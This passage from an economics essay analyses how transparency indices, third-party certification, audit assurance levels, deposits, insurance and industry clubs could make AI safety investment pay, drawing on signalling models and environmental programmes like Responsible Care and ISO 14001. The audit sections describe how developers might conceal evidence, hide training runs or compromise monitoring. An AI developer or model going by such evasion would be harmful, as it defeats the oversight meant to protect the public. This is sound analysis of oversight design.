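The average had been 58 in 2024, but only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter, so the fall does not measure a change in developers' behaviour. Some developers did stop disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

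The indicators on capabilities, risks and mitigations (the safeguards a developer adds during training) are the most relevant to safety:

| What the 13 developers disclosed | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what they trained for, considered or added | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Evaluation results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the evaluation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score on all indicators in the group | 40% | 32% | 37% |

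The averages in the bottom row make the three subjects look similar, mainly because many developers list the risks they have considered and the safeguards they use. Far fewer publish results for either. Twelve of the 13 developers reported how capable their models were, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the findings at launch. Three reported how well their mitigations worked.

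Nearly all developers have published capability results, perhaps because a developer that published none would look strange beside its rivals. But these results are hard to verify. Only two developers published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

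Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because those results help sell the product, whereas risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Disclosing risks therefore costs more, and it may also earn less because buyers pay little for the protection of outsiders. A developer could keep quiet about risks to outsiders without losing many sales, and might do so even if publishing were free.

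Developers that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more. The four in the sample averaged 68, more than double the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. The theory would predict this if business buyers ask more questions and are better at interpreting missing answers. But the group is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

IBM's score shows that extensive disclosure is possible, but other developers might lose more of their competitive advantage by disclosing as much. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, a small fraction of the cost of a state-of-the-art model, so its rivals may have less to learn from its methods.

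There is also some evidence that companies disclose more when asked. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. At the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were protecting their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the explanation fits Milgrom's condition that the buyer must be able to detect withholding, because a standard list of questions makes a missing answer easier to notice.

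The effect probably does not extend to companies that refuse to take part and are left out of the ranking. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia all declined and received no score. A sceptical buyer would treat a missing score as worse than a low one, but a reader of the ranking may not notice that these companies are absent.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also describes "systemic opacity in key areas" and argues for independent checks of safety claims. It adds little independent support, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and also leads the index.

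### Why a transparency score is not a safety score

A developer gets a point for publishing a risk evaluation, whatever the results. The scorers judged whether a disclosure was specific enough to meet the indicator, but did not test whether it was true. The index therefore can't replace the verification that the unravelling argument requires.

The total score is also a poor guide to how much a developer discloses about safety. Only ten of the 100 indicators come under risks and mitigations, although others cover related matters such as incident reporting and the level of risk a developer would consider too high for release. Disclosing water use counts for as much as disclosing the results of a risk evaluation, so a developer could raise its score considerably by describing its data centres without disclosing anything new about whether its model is dangerous.

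IBM's 60-point lead over OpenAI therefore doesn't show that IBM's model is safer, and the two models differ so much in capability that the comparison would mean little anyway. The scores also describe companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so they don't cover later models or more capable ones that a company was using only internally.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. A developer gets the same zero for risk evaluation whether it never tested for a risk, found a serious problem and did not disclose it, or found nothing wrong and saw no commercial reason to publish.

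## How a certificate can make safety investment pay

A transparency score rewards a developer for publishing its results, whatever they are, whereas a certifier examines the system and can refuse to certify it. In the running example, whether certification makes safety investment worthwhile depends on the certification cost (k), which every applicant pays, and the false-pass rate (φ), the probability that an unsafe applicant passes. We assume for now that the certifier reports honestly, whoever is paying it.

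### Keeping shirkers out

Suppose an examination costs 25 and passes every safe applicant but only one in five unsafe ones. If buyers fully trust the certificate, it is worth 100. An unsafe developer has a 20% chance of passing, so it would expect to earn 20 from applying. That is less than the cost of the examination, so it does not apply. A safe developer has 75 left after paying for the examination, so investing in safety pays if it costs the developer no more than 75. Buyers are right to trust the certificate because only safe developers apply. Under this scheme, 37.5% of developers invest, compared with none without it.

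This separating equilibrium needs two conditions:

- Shirkers stay out if k is at least φv.
- Safe developers apply if c is at most v − k.

In Spence's model of education, the signal is more costly for less productive people to acquire. In certification, every applicant pays the same for the examination, but a developer that shirks on safety is less likely to receive a certificate.

The same rule appears in work on drug approval. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov 2014) considers a company that knows its drug doesn't work but could pass a trial by luck. The regulator can deter such companies by keeping the probability of approving a bad drug below the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval. In the notation used here, φ must be below k/v. A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov 2016), puts this ratio at about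 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final stage of testing before approval. This limit is more lenient than the conventional 5% error rate.

### Why a cheaper examination can reduce safety

Now suppose the examination costs only 15 and is just as accurate. If the certificate is still worth 100, a shirker who applies pays 15 and gets back 20 on average, so shirkers start to apply. Some pass, and buyers pay less for the certificate because they know some holders are unsafe. Shirkers keep entering until the certificate's value falls to 75, because a 20% chance of getting a certificate worth 75 is worth exactly the 15 that the examination costs.

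At that point 75% of certificate holders are safe. A safe developer has 60 left after paying for the examination, so developers invest only if safety costs them 60 or less. Making the examination cheaper has reduced the share of developers that invest from 37.5% to 30%.

It has also increased total spending on examinations. Of every 100 developers, 30 invest and pass. Another 50 apply without investing, and 10 of them pass. The certifier conducts 80 examinations at a total cost of 1,200. At the higher price, it would conduct 37.5 on average, at a total cost of about 940.

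More generally, shirkers are indifferent about applying when the certificate is worth k/φ. A safe developer then has k/φ − k left to cover its safety investment. The highest cost at which developers invest is therefore:

- k(1 − φ)/φ when k is below φv
- v − k when k is at least φv

The first amount rises with k and the second falls, so investment is highest where they meet, at k = φv, which gives a cutoff of (1 − φ)v. With a false-pass rate of 0.2, the best certification cost is 20, and the 40% of developers whose cost of investing is 80 or less invest.

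The first formula stops working when the examination is so cheap that every developer that hasn't invested applies. In the example, this happens below 12.5. The certificate is then worth 62.5, and investing raises a developer's chance of getting it from 20% to 100%, which is worth 50. Developers with costs up to 50 therefore invest even if the examination is free. (This depends on a fairly low false-pass rate, and loose labels do worse.)

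| Certification cost (k) | Shirkers that apply, as a share of all developers | Value of the certificate | Share of developers that invest | Net gain to society, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 62.5 | 25% | 31.25 |
| 12.5 | 75% | 62.5 | 25% | 18.75 |
| 15 | 50% | 75 | 30% | 24 |
| 20 | None | 100 | 40% | 36 |
| 25 | None | 100 | 37.5% | 32.8 |
| 50 | None | 100 | 25% | 18.75 |

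The last column counts the external benefit and subtracts what everyone spends on examinations. A free examination does better on this measure than one costing 15, although fewer developers invest, because shirkers spend nothing when they apply. The worst of the cheap examinations costs about 12.5, too little to keep shirkers from applying but enough to make their applications a serious waste.

A higher cost can make the certificate more impressive, as in the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, but in the running example this is true only up to a cost of 20. Beyond that, every holder is already safe, and a higher cost only deters some safe developers from getting certified.

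A certifier's pass rate is a poor guide to its quality. When the examination costs 25, every applicant passes because the shirkers don't apply. A worthless examination that failed nobody would have the same pass rate. Tetenov notes that a regulator with a successful deterrent cannot see whom it has deterred. To distinguish the two certifiers, outsiders would have to submit systems with known faults and count how many passed.

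These results assume that each developer takes the certificate's value as given, which may not be true in a market with few sellers. *Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly* (2019) studies two sellers that set their own prices, and finds that even a free, imperfect test can separate good products from bad ones. It attributes this to the way each seller's price responds to the other's. Presumably the worse seller sometimes prefers to let its rival stand out and charge more, because two products that look alike must compete on price.

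However, sellers in such a market may not want an accurate examination. In the laboratory experiments in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025), sellers earned more when certification was inaccurate, especially if their products were of similar quality. Random errors made similar products look different, which weakened price competition. Quality was fixed in these experiments, so they do not test whether accuracy encourages investment. But they give a reason to doubt that developers will demand the most accurate examination available.

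### Accuracy and strictness

A more accurate examination can solve the problem that a cheaper one creates. If an examination costs 15, reducing the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 0.15 is enough to keep shirkers out, and the investment cutoff rises from 60 to 85. Reducing the rate further has no effect in the example, because no unsafe developers are applying.

Real examiners also fail some safe applicants. Suppose a stricter examination halves the false-pass rate from 0.2 to 0.1 but fails one safe applicant in five. A safe developer then expects to earn 80 from applying instead of 100. If the examination costs 15, the extra strictness still helps slightly, raising the cutoff from 60 to 65. If it costs 25, shirkers would not have applied even under the looser examination, so the extra strictness only lowers the cutoff, from 75 to 55.

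Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this trade-off for companies that decide whether to seek approval and how large a trial to run. They count it as an error when a company never submits a good product, just as when the regulator rejects one. A more lenient test encourages companies to submit weaker products, while a very strict one deters them from submitting good ones. When they applied the model to three categories of drugs, the usual 5% threshold fitted typical revenues fairly well. Drugs that would earn little are the hardest case, because their makers may not find a trial worthwhile even when the drug works. A small developer with a safe but unprofitable AI system would be in a similar position.

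Certifiers can also correct errors after an examination. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which considers certificates for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, recommends monitoring, liability and suspension to deal with unsafe agents that pass, and appeals or re-examination for qualified agents that fail. The paper also shows that a certifier that wants more confidence in its verdicts ends up applying a stricter standard, because applicants need a margin of safety to allow for measurement error.

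### When nobody trusts the certificate

Like Spence's model, the running example also has a pooling equilibrium, in which buyers think the certificate is worthless and no developer applies.

This outcome is less plausible if the examination costs at least φv. A shirker would lose money by applying even if buyers trusted the certificate completely, so buyers who see a developer pay for the examination can infer that it expects to pass. If the examination costs less, the applicant could easily be a shirker. But buyers can draw this inference only if they know roughly what the examination costs and how often it misses faults, and a new certifier has no record to show them.

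At least a quarter of the market would have to trust a certificate that costs 25. Otherwise, it would earn a developer less than 25 on average, and even a developer whose safety work cost nothing would not apply. A few large buyers could make up that quarter. The Decoder reports that Miles Brundage expects big companies to demand audits before they use AI in critical processes, and insurers to demand them before covering businesses that depend on it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that his institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), plans some pilot audits but is not trying to become the auditor itself. These pilots could give buyers their first evidence of what an audit catches.

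### Pledges that cost an unsafe developer more

An examination fee can deter safe developers as well as shirkers, because both pay it. A deposit that the certifier keeps only if the applicant fails is better targeted. Suppose the examination costs 15, the false-pass rate is 0.2, and each applicant also deposits 6.25. A shirker loses the deposit 80% of the time, an average loss of 5, which removes its profit from applying. Safe developers always get the deposit back, so developers now invest in safety if doing so costs them up to 85, rather than only up to 60. If the examiner sometimes failed safe applicants, the deposit would deter some of them too.

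Reputation can serve as a deposit too. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, whose condition buyers cannot check from a listing. Sellers could pay a company to grade the card, grade it themselves, or make no claim. They were more likely to pay for grading if the card was valuable, and more likely to grade it themselves if they had a good reputation.

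Kido and Ohtsubo explain this pattern with a model in which a false claim damages the seller's reputation. For example, if 30% of cards are in good condition and bad ones are worthless, lying about a bad card raises its price from 30% to 100% of a good card's value. If the lie would cost the seller 70 in future business, it doesn't pay when a good card is worth less than 100. For much more valuable cards, the seller needs an independent grader. The sellers were not randomly assigned to these choices, so other explanations are possible, but the pattern in the listings fits the model well.

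Buyers can inspect a card when it arrives but can't easily verify a claim about AI safety, so reputation is a better guarantee for claims about cards than for claims about AI safety.

A written pledge makes the penalty explicit. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models firms, such as radiology practices and translation agencies, that let AI do most of the work and keep people to catch its mistakes. The paper is about this human backup, not frontier developers. Clients cannot see whether the staff are still skilled enough to catch errors, so the firm promises to pay clients who can prove that an error got through.

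Suppose the AI fails on 25% of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that the staff miss. Skilled staff catch 80% of failures and unskilled staff catch 20%. If each firm pledges 200 per job, the skilled firm expects to pay out 6 per job and the unskilled firm 24. This difference of 18 grows in proportion to the pledge, which satisfies the **single-crossing condition** that increasing the signal must cost the worse type more than it costs the better type.

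In Bauer's model, the difference in cost is t × ι × Δρ × D. D is the pledge, t is the probability that the AI fails and that the failure would be provable if the staff missed it (0.15 here), and Δρ is the gap between the two firms' catch rates (0.6). ι is the share of the difference that the firm itself pays, which is 1 when the firm has no insurance.

As with the examination fee, separation requires that the skilled firm gains from the pledge and the unskilled firm does not. Suppose clients would pay 20 more per job for skilled staff, and administering the pledge costs 2. Clients also pay 6 for the compensation they expect to receive from a skilled firm. With a pledge of 200, a skilled firm receives 26 and pays out 8 on average, while an unskilled firm that copies it receives 26 and also pays 26. The pledge must therefore be at least 200 to keep the unskilled firm out. (These figures ignore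 the client's cost of making a claim, which Bauer includes.)

Insurance can weaken or eliminate this signal. If an insurer covers 90% of the pledge and charges both firms the same premium, the difference in their costs falls from 18 to 1.8. If it covers the whole pledge on the same terms, the difference disappears and the pledge no longer distinguishes the firms. An insurer that inspects each firm and sets premiums by risk restores the difference, because the unskilled firm pays more.

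In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone has no reason to inspect, because it pays for the inspection while clients and skilled firms get the benefit. This casts doubt on the hope that insurers will drive demand for AI audits. Real insurers may have more reason to inspect because they can refuse risky customers, an option Bauer's main results exclude. Even so, a developer's insurance policy is weak evidence of safety unless the insurer examined the developer before setting the price.

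The model also allows only one pledge or none, and it has an equilibrium in which nobody makes the pledge. Its numerical scenarios are not estimates.

A similar pledge by an AI developer might have to be very large. If an unsafe system in the running example had a 10% chance of causing a failure that someone could trace to the developer, then with no examination the pledge would have to be 1,000 to cancel a shirker's gain of 100. If the chance were 1%, the pledge would have to be 10,000, or $10 billion. A pledge is also worth only as much as the victims could collect.

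Combining a pledge with an examination reduces the pledge required. If the examination costs 5 and passes one shirker in five, a pledge of 750 is enough at the 10% failure rate, and developers would invest in safety if doing so costs them up to 95. But the combination still does little about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer, or about harm that nobody can trace to the developer.

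### Effort moves to what the examiner tests

The running example treats safety as a single purchase, but a real developer must divide its effort among many safety tasks, and an examiner can measure only some of them well. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, rewarding that task can draw effort away from the other, so a weaker reward may produce better work overall.

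Suppose an AI developer's safety engineers can either train a model to refuse harmful requests, which the examiner tests, or protect the model from theft, which the examiner does not test. The first engineer on each task saves the developer about $300,000, and each additional engineer on the same task saves $10,000 less than the one before. Because safety engineers are scarce, each one costs $10,000 more to hire than the last, so the tenth costs $100,000 and the twentieth costs $200,000.

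Without a certificate, the developer hires 20 engineers and puts ten on each task, because the last engineer on either task saves 20 and costs 20. If a certificate with graded scores adds 15 in revenue for each engineer working on refusals, the developer hires 25 engineers, with 20 on refusals and only five on security.

| | Engineers on refusals (tested) | Engineers on security (untested) | Total |
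|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Certificate tests refusals | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Certificate tests one task, chosen at random | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The certified part of safety has improved, and the developer spends more on safety in total. But the certificate has made the public less safe if a security engineer prevents more than twice as much harm as an engineer working on refusals.

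The shift happens because the two tasks compete for scarce engineers. If the developer could hire any number of engineers at 20 each, it would put 25 on refusals and keep ten on security. Some safety work also helps with several problems at once, so testing for one problem could help with the others. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap and how easily a developer can expand its safety team.

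The last row of the table shows one remedy. If the developer doesn't know which task the examiner will choose, it has equal reason to work on both. This doesn't help with anything the examiner can't test.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily focus on what is simplest to examine rather than what matters most for risk. An auditor might approve a company's flagship model and miss a more dangerous internal one, or test a version of the product with different filters from the one customers use. A company might also protect its public product well but leave its training systems exposed, so that a thief could copy the model from them and run it without the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe these as auditing errors, not as evidence that developers have shifted effort in response to audits. But a developer that knew where auditors were not looking would have a reason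 to put less effort into safety there.

One proposed remedy is to use test environments in which the developer cannot see or influence the tests. This should make it harder to prepare for particular questions, but it would also make the examination more expensive.

### Grading how much an audit can establish

Buyers who see only "passed" on a certificate have to guess how thorough the examiner was. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper sets out AVERI's proposal, would assign each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

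| Level | Typical length | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
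| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of a model, see a limited amount of private information, and accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can investigate any part of the company. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams, and would be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries.

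Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, with enough investment. Their tentative dates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4.

A level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. A thorough audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The numbered scale makes it easy for a buyer to misread "AAL-3" as "safer than AAL-1".

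A single false-pass rate, φ, is also too simple, because the rate depends on the audit's level and on whether the developer is deceptive. An AAL-1 audit might catch most careless developers but almost none that lie competently. For a shirker willing to conceal evidence, φ could therefore be close to 1 at AAL-1 and much lower at AAL-3.

The estimated fees are too small to deter such a shirker. If safety were worth $100 million to a developer's customers, an audit costing $600,000 would deter shirkers only if it passed fewer than 0.6% of them. For a $1 million audit, the limit would be 1%. The developer's staff time and any delay to its launch also count towards k, and could easily exceed the auditor's fee. Even so, an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would probably need a penalty for failure to deter a determined shirker.

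Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before auditors publish their findings. This is sensible when a developer has made an honest mistake, but it can also reward developers for leaving faults unfixed until after the audit. If a fix costs the same before and after the audit, a developer can submit an unsafe system and pay for the fix only if the auditor catches the fault. With a false-pass rate of 0.2, the developer avoids that cost one time in five.

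Charging for a second examination would remove this advantage. In the example with an examination cost of 25, a developer with a safety cost of 75 saves 15 on average by waiting to be caught. If it had to pay another 25 to be examined again, that fee would cost it 20 on average, more than it saves by waiting, so it would do better to make the system safe before the first examination.

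## Membership clubs: standards, monitoring and expulsion

A club has a continuing relationship with its members, whereas a certifier can examine a system, report the result and leave. Most of the theory and evidence on such clubs comes from environmental programmes, in which firms promise to do more than the law requires. The problem resembles that of AI safety because outsiders can't easily see how a chemical plant manages its waste, and much of the benefit of managing it well goes to people who never buy the plant's products.

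### What a club adds to a certificate

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, which covers goods such as golf courses that many people can use at once but whose owners can keep outsiders off. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reviews how this theory applies to environmental programmes, where the shared good is a reputation. One member can use the club's name without leaving less of it for the others, and non-members can't use it. Members pay some fees but spend more on meeting the standard.

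A club's standard is more credible than one a firm announces on its own, because club rules are usually harder to change than a single company's policy. Joint publicity is also more effective, since a buyer who has learned what one mark means doesn't have to read a dozen company policies.

A shared reputation attracts free riders. If a club improves the public image of a whole industry, firms that never joined also benefit. Inside the club, a member can shirk by using the club's name without doing the work the club requires. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, publication of information about members, and sanctions. All three cost money, so a club has to decide how much enforcement it needs to protect its reputation.

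Members and buyers also have to trust the sponsor that runs the club. Once the club's name is well known, the sponsor could quietly relax the standard, or tighten it after members have spent so much on meeting it that they can't afford to leave. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes both difficult by requiring two-thirds of the members that helped develop a standard, and three-quarters of all voting members, to approve any change to it.

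Even an honest club may earn its members little. Investors or customers may punish firms that stay out but pay no more to firms that join. Buyers also have a reason to free ride on environmental clubs, because they enjoy cleaner air whoever pays for it, which is another example of the external-harm gap. Some programmes narrow this gap by offering buyers a private benefit, as the American Energy Star scheme does through lower electricity bills. Buyers might similarly pay more for an AI club's mark if it covered reliability as well as protection against misuse by strangers.

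### Choosing how strict to be

A stricter standard achieves more per member but attracts fewer members. With an examination cost of 25, the strict standard in the running example attracts the 37.5% of developers with costs up to 75. Each member averts 50 of outside harm, an average of 18.75 per developer across the industry.

Suppose the club instead adopts a basic standard that costs half as much to meet. Buyers pay a premium of only 70 for it, and each member averts outside harm of 20. The examination still costs 25, so a developer joins if half of c is no more than 45, which means c is no more than 90. The club now includes 45% of developers, a fifth more than before, but it averts outside harm of only 9 per developer in the industry.

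The basic standard would have to avert about 42 units of harm per member to match the strict one. If it averted 20 per member, even universal membership would avert only slightly more harm in total than the strict club does with 37.5% membership.

A club can also offer both a strict tier and a basic one. The American green-building programme LEED has four tiers, from Certified to Platinum. If buyers can tell the strict tier from the basic one, developers with c up to 60 earn more from the strict tier, and those with c between 60 and 90 choose the basic one.

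| | Strict standard | Basic standard | Both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of developers that join | 37.5% | 45% | 30% strict, 15% basic |
| Outside harm averted, averaged over all developers | 18.75 | 9 | 18 |
| Net gain to society, averaged over all developers | 32.8 | 19.1 | 32.6 |

The tiered club has as many members as the basic one but averts slightly less harm than the strict club. The lower tier brings in developers with costs between 75 and 90, who would have done nothing without it, but it also leads developers with costs between 60 and 75 to do less than they otherwise would. With other numbers, the first effect could outweigh the second, so this isn't a general argument against tiers. But a club can't judge a lower tier only by how many members it adds.

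All these figures assume that the false-pass rate is low enough to keep shirkers out, as in the separating equilibrium for a single certificate.

### When more members make a club worse

In the running example, buyers pay for safety itself, so a mark is worth as much to the hundredth member as to the first. In some clubs, though, the mark's value depends on how many members there are. Potoski and Prakash point out that new members at first make a club better known, but that membership does little to identify the leaders once everyone belongs.

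*Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models this kind of crowding. The firms are identical, and each sells one unit. Club members meet an environmental standard, and buyers pay extra only for the private benefit of a greener product. The club's cost per member falls at first as more firms share the fixed expenses, then rises, for example because a large club is harder to monitor. The results would be the same if the crowding came from buyers, who might value a mark less once it was common.

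In this invented example, the standard is fixed and each member earns 30 before paying its share of the club's costs. That share falls to 10 as the club grows to 20 members. Beyond 20, the share rises, always equalling half the number of members.

| Members | Club cost per member | Profit per member | Total profit | Total gain if each member averts 5 of outside harm | Total gain if each averts 30 |
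|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 | 600 | 1,350 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,800 |

If any firm that meets the standard can join, firms keep joining until the club has 60 members and no profit is left. Each new member ignores the cost it imposes on the others, which tends to make the club too large, and the harm it averts for outsiders, which tends to make it too small. With these numbers, the two errors cancel when each member averts outside harm of exactly 30. An open club is too large if each member averts less than that, and too small if each averts more.

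The best size therefore depends on the outside benefit, but different sponsors pursue different aims:

- An **industry association** wants the highest profit per member, so it would stop at 20. It would also choose the standard that is most profitable, and ignore harm to outsiders because buyers don't pay to avert it.
- A **campaign group** wants the greatest total benefit to the environment. It would choose a stricter standard than industry and admit firms until their profits had gone.
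- A **government** wants the greatest total gain, but usually has to treat firms equally and admit all that qualify. Since open entry removes the profits, only the outside benefit is left for it to maximize, and it ends up making the same choices as the campaign group.

A government that could charge for entry would do better. If each member prevented outside harm worth 5, an extra charge of 12.5 would stop the club growing at its best size of 35 members. If each prevented harm worth 50, the government would want 80 members and have to subsidize each of them by 10.

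Without that power, a government may prefer to let someone else run the club. In the example, an industry club of 20 firms is better than an open club of 60 if each member averts less than 10 of outside harm, and worse if each averts more. The industry club must be allowed to turn away qualified firms, but competition law may forbid this. Van 't Veld and Kotchen show that a government might therefore want to waive that law when the outside benefit is small.

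This argument for industry clubs is weak for frontier AI if the product mainly endangers people who never bought it. An industry sponsor would then set too low a standard and admit too few firms. Crowding may also matter less in an industry with few developers, although qualified examiners are scarce and their fees could rise as more developers joined.

### What makes expulsion a threat

A club can rarely impose a heavier penalty than expulsion, because a member can leave rather than pay a fine. Van 't Veld and Kotchen work out how profitable membership has to be for expulsion to deter cheating.

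In their model, the club catches a cheating member with probability q in each period and expels it permanently. Money in the next period is worth only a fraction δ of money now. A member stays honest if

profit from honest membership ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − q)/q × the cost it could save by cheating.

Suppose a member could save 20 a year by cheating and δ is 0.9. If the club catches half of all cheats each year, an honest profit of 2 a year is enough to deter cheating. If it catches a fifth, the profit has to be 8. If it catches one in twenty, the profit has to be 38, almost twice the saving from cheating.

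Open entry weakens the threat of expulsion. As firms join and profits shrink, members have less to lose, and once profits reach zero they comply only if cheating is certain to be detected. In the running example, developers whose costs are just below the cutoff would also lose little if expelled, because they gain little from joining.

Whether buyers hear about expulsions also matters. If they do, firms stop joining once one more member would lower profits enough to make everyone cheat, because they can foresee that buyers would notice the expulsions and abandon the mark. Profits therefore stay high enough to keep members honest. If expulsions are secret, firms keep joining, and buyers who understand this don't trust any open club with imperfect monitoring.

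This account assumes that firms and buyers can foresee a lot. Even if they can't, buyers won't abandon a firm for cheating unless they know it cheated, so a club that expels members quietly to protect its image gives up most of its power over the remaining members.

### Responsible Care, a club without sanctions

The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in 1989. Thousands of people had died after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% to 58% over the 1980s. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones.

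The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of work companies should do but not what results they should achieve. One, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The programme required no outside checks. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

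King and Lenox's study, published in 2000, covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 of the programme's member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared the total with that expected for a facility of its size in its part of the industry, and averaged the results for each firm.

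At the start, members were dirtier than comparable firms. This fits the worry that poor performers join clubs without checks and use membership as cover. Larger and better-known firms were also more likely to join, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Membership in Responsible Care did not appear to help firms reduce their relative emissions. In one set of estimates, members reduced them more slowly than non-members. In another, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, but this method estimates the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care brought no detectable improvement than that it did harm.

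The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit. The study also measures only toxic releases, and Responsible Care might have done better in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

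King and Lenox conclude that clubs may need sanctions imposed by informed outsiders. They contrast the failed programme, which had no sanctions, with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which had a government regulator behind it. But one programme isn't enough to prove that the lack of sanctions caused the failure, because its vague codes are another plausible cause.

The chemical industry later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King's Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says later research "seems to suggest" a positive effect, with members becoming more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated.

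This is encouraging but weak evidence. King gives no figures, and the paper he cites for it is, judging by its title, about a different programme, ISO 14001. He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern about danger. That would explain why the industry wanted the programme, but higher share prices don't show that plants became safer.

### ISO 14001 and the value of an outside audit

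ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. A facility has to review its practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities and set up a process for correcting problems. Getting started costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Like the Responsible Care codes, the standard prescribes management practices rather than results, but certified facilities undergo an outside audit every year.

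*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash, covers 3,709 American facilities subject to air-pollution law, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. It measures how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of the rules.

The raw difference was small. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (Even these figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, and 96% of the sample had no certificate.)

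Facilities choose whether to join, so a raw comparison could overstate or understate the effect of certification. Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its past record, size, inspections and neighbourhood, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

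So most of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's earlier emissions affect its later compliance only by influencing whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the law mostly regulates equipment and procedures, not the amount a facility emits. But a badly run plant might both emit more and break more rules. They got similar results from several other statistical models, but acknowledge that other programmes the facilities had joined might explain some of the improvement.

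The estimated effect was a little smaller, at 6.5 points, among facilities that already had a perfect record. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. Both findings are reasons not to admit only the industry's leaders, because a club of leaders mostly rewards firms for what they were already doing.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001's outside audits prevent deliberate shirking, and managers and regulators told them much the same. But comparing the two programmes doesn't show that outside audits work, because one study measures emissions and the other compliance with the law. The programmes might look more alike if someone tested them in the same way. ISO 14001 also had no strong sanctions, and no clear way to punish members that fell short beyond the annual audit needed to keep the certificate. If the programme worked, regular checks may matter more than severe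 punishment.

Other programmes have had mixed results too. Potoski and Prakash's later review finds modest improvements from ISO 14001 in several countries and no discernible effect from an American programme for ski resorts. An Indian scheme that rated pulp and paper mills improved the dirtiest mills but not the cleanest.

### Why generous programmes stay small

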